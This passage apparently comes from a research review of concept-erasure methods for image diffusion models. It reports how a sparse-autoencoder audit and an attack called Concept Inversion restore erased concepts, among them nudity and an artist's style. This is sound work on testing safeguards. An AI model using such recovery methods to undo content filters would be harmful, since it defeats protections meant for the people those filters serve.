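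Still, the audit adds the same direction at every patch, which contains no information about where a cat's head or legs should go, so the erased model probably supplies that arrangement itself. This would make sense for ESD-x and UCE, which change only cross-attention and so may do little more than stop the prompt from triggering the denoiser's ability to draw the object. Cats returned much less often with ESD-u, which changes the other layers, though bicycles and nudity did return.

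Failing to recover a concept does not prove that it is gone. The audit hardly restored Van Gogh's style after ESD-x, but Concept Inversion, an attack that learns a new token from reference pictures, restored it in every test picture.

The audit also provides some indirect support for SAeUron. In the cat test on new scenes, Shi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing features, using edits of the same size. Features chosen by SAeUron's score restored a cat in 21 of 48 pictures, compared with 8 for the audit's own score and none for the random controls. At least for cats, SAeUron's score seems to find features that help draw the animal.

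PEAK would be a good eraser to audit next because its main robustness tests all use prompt-based attacks. A fair audit would rely on SAEs not used in its fine-tuning and examine several blocks.
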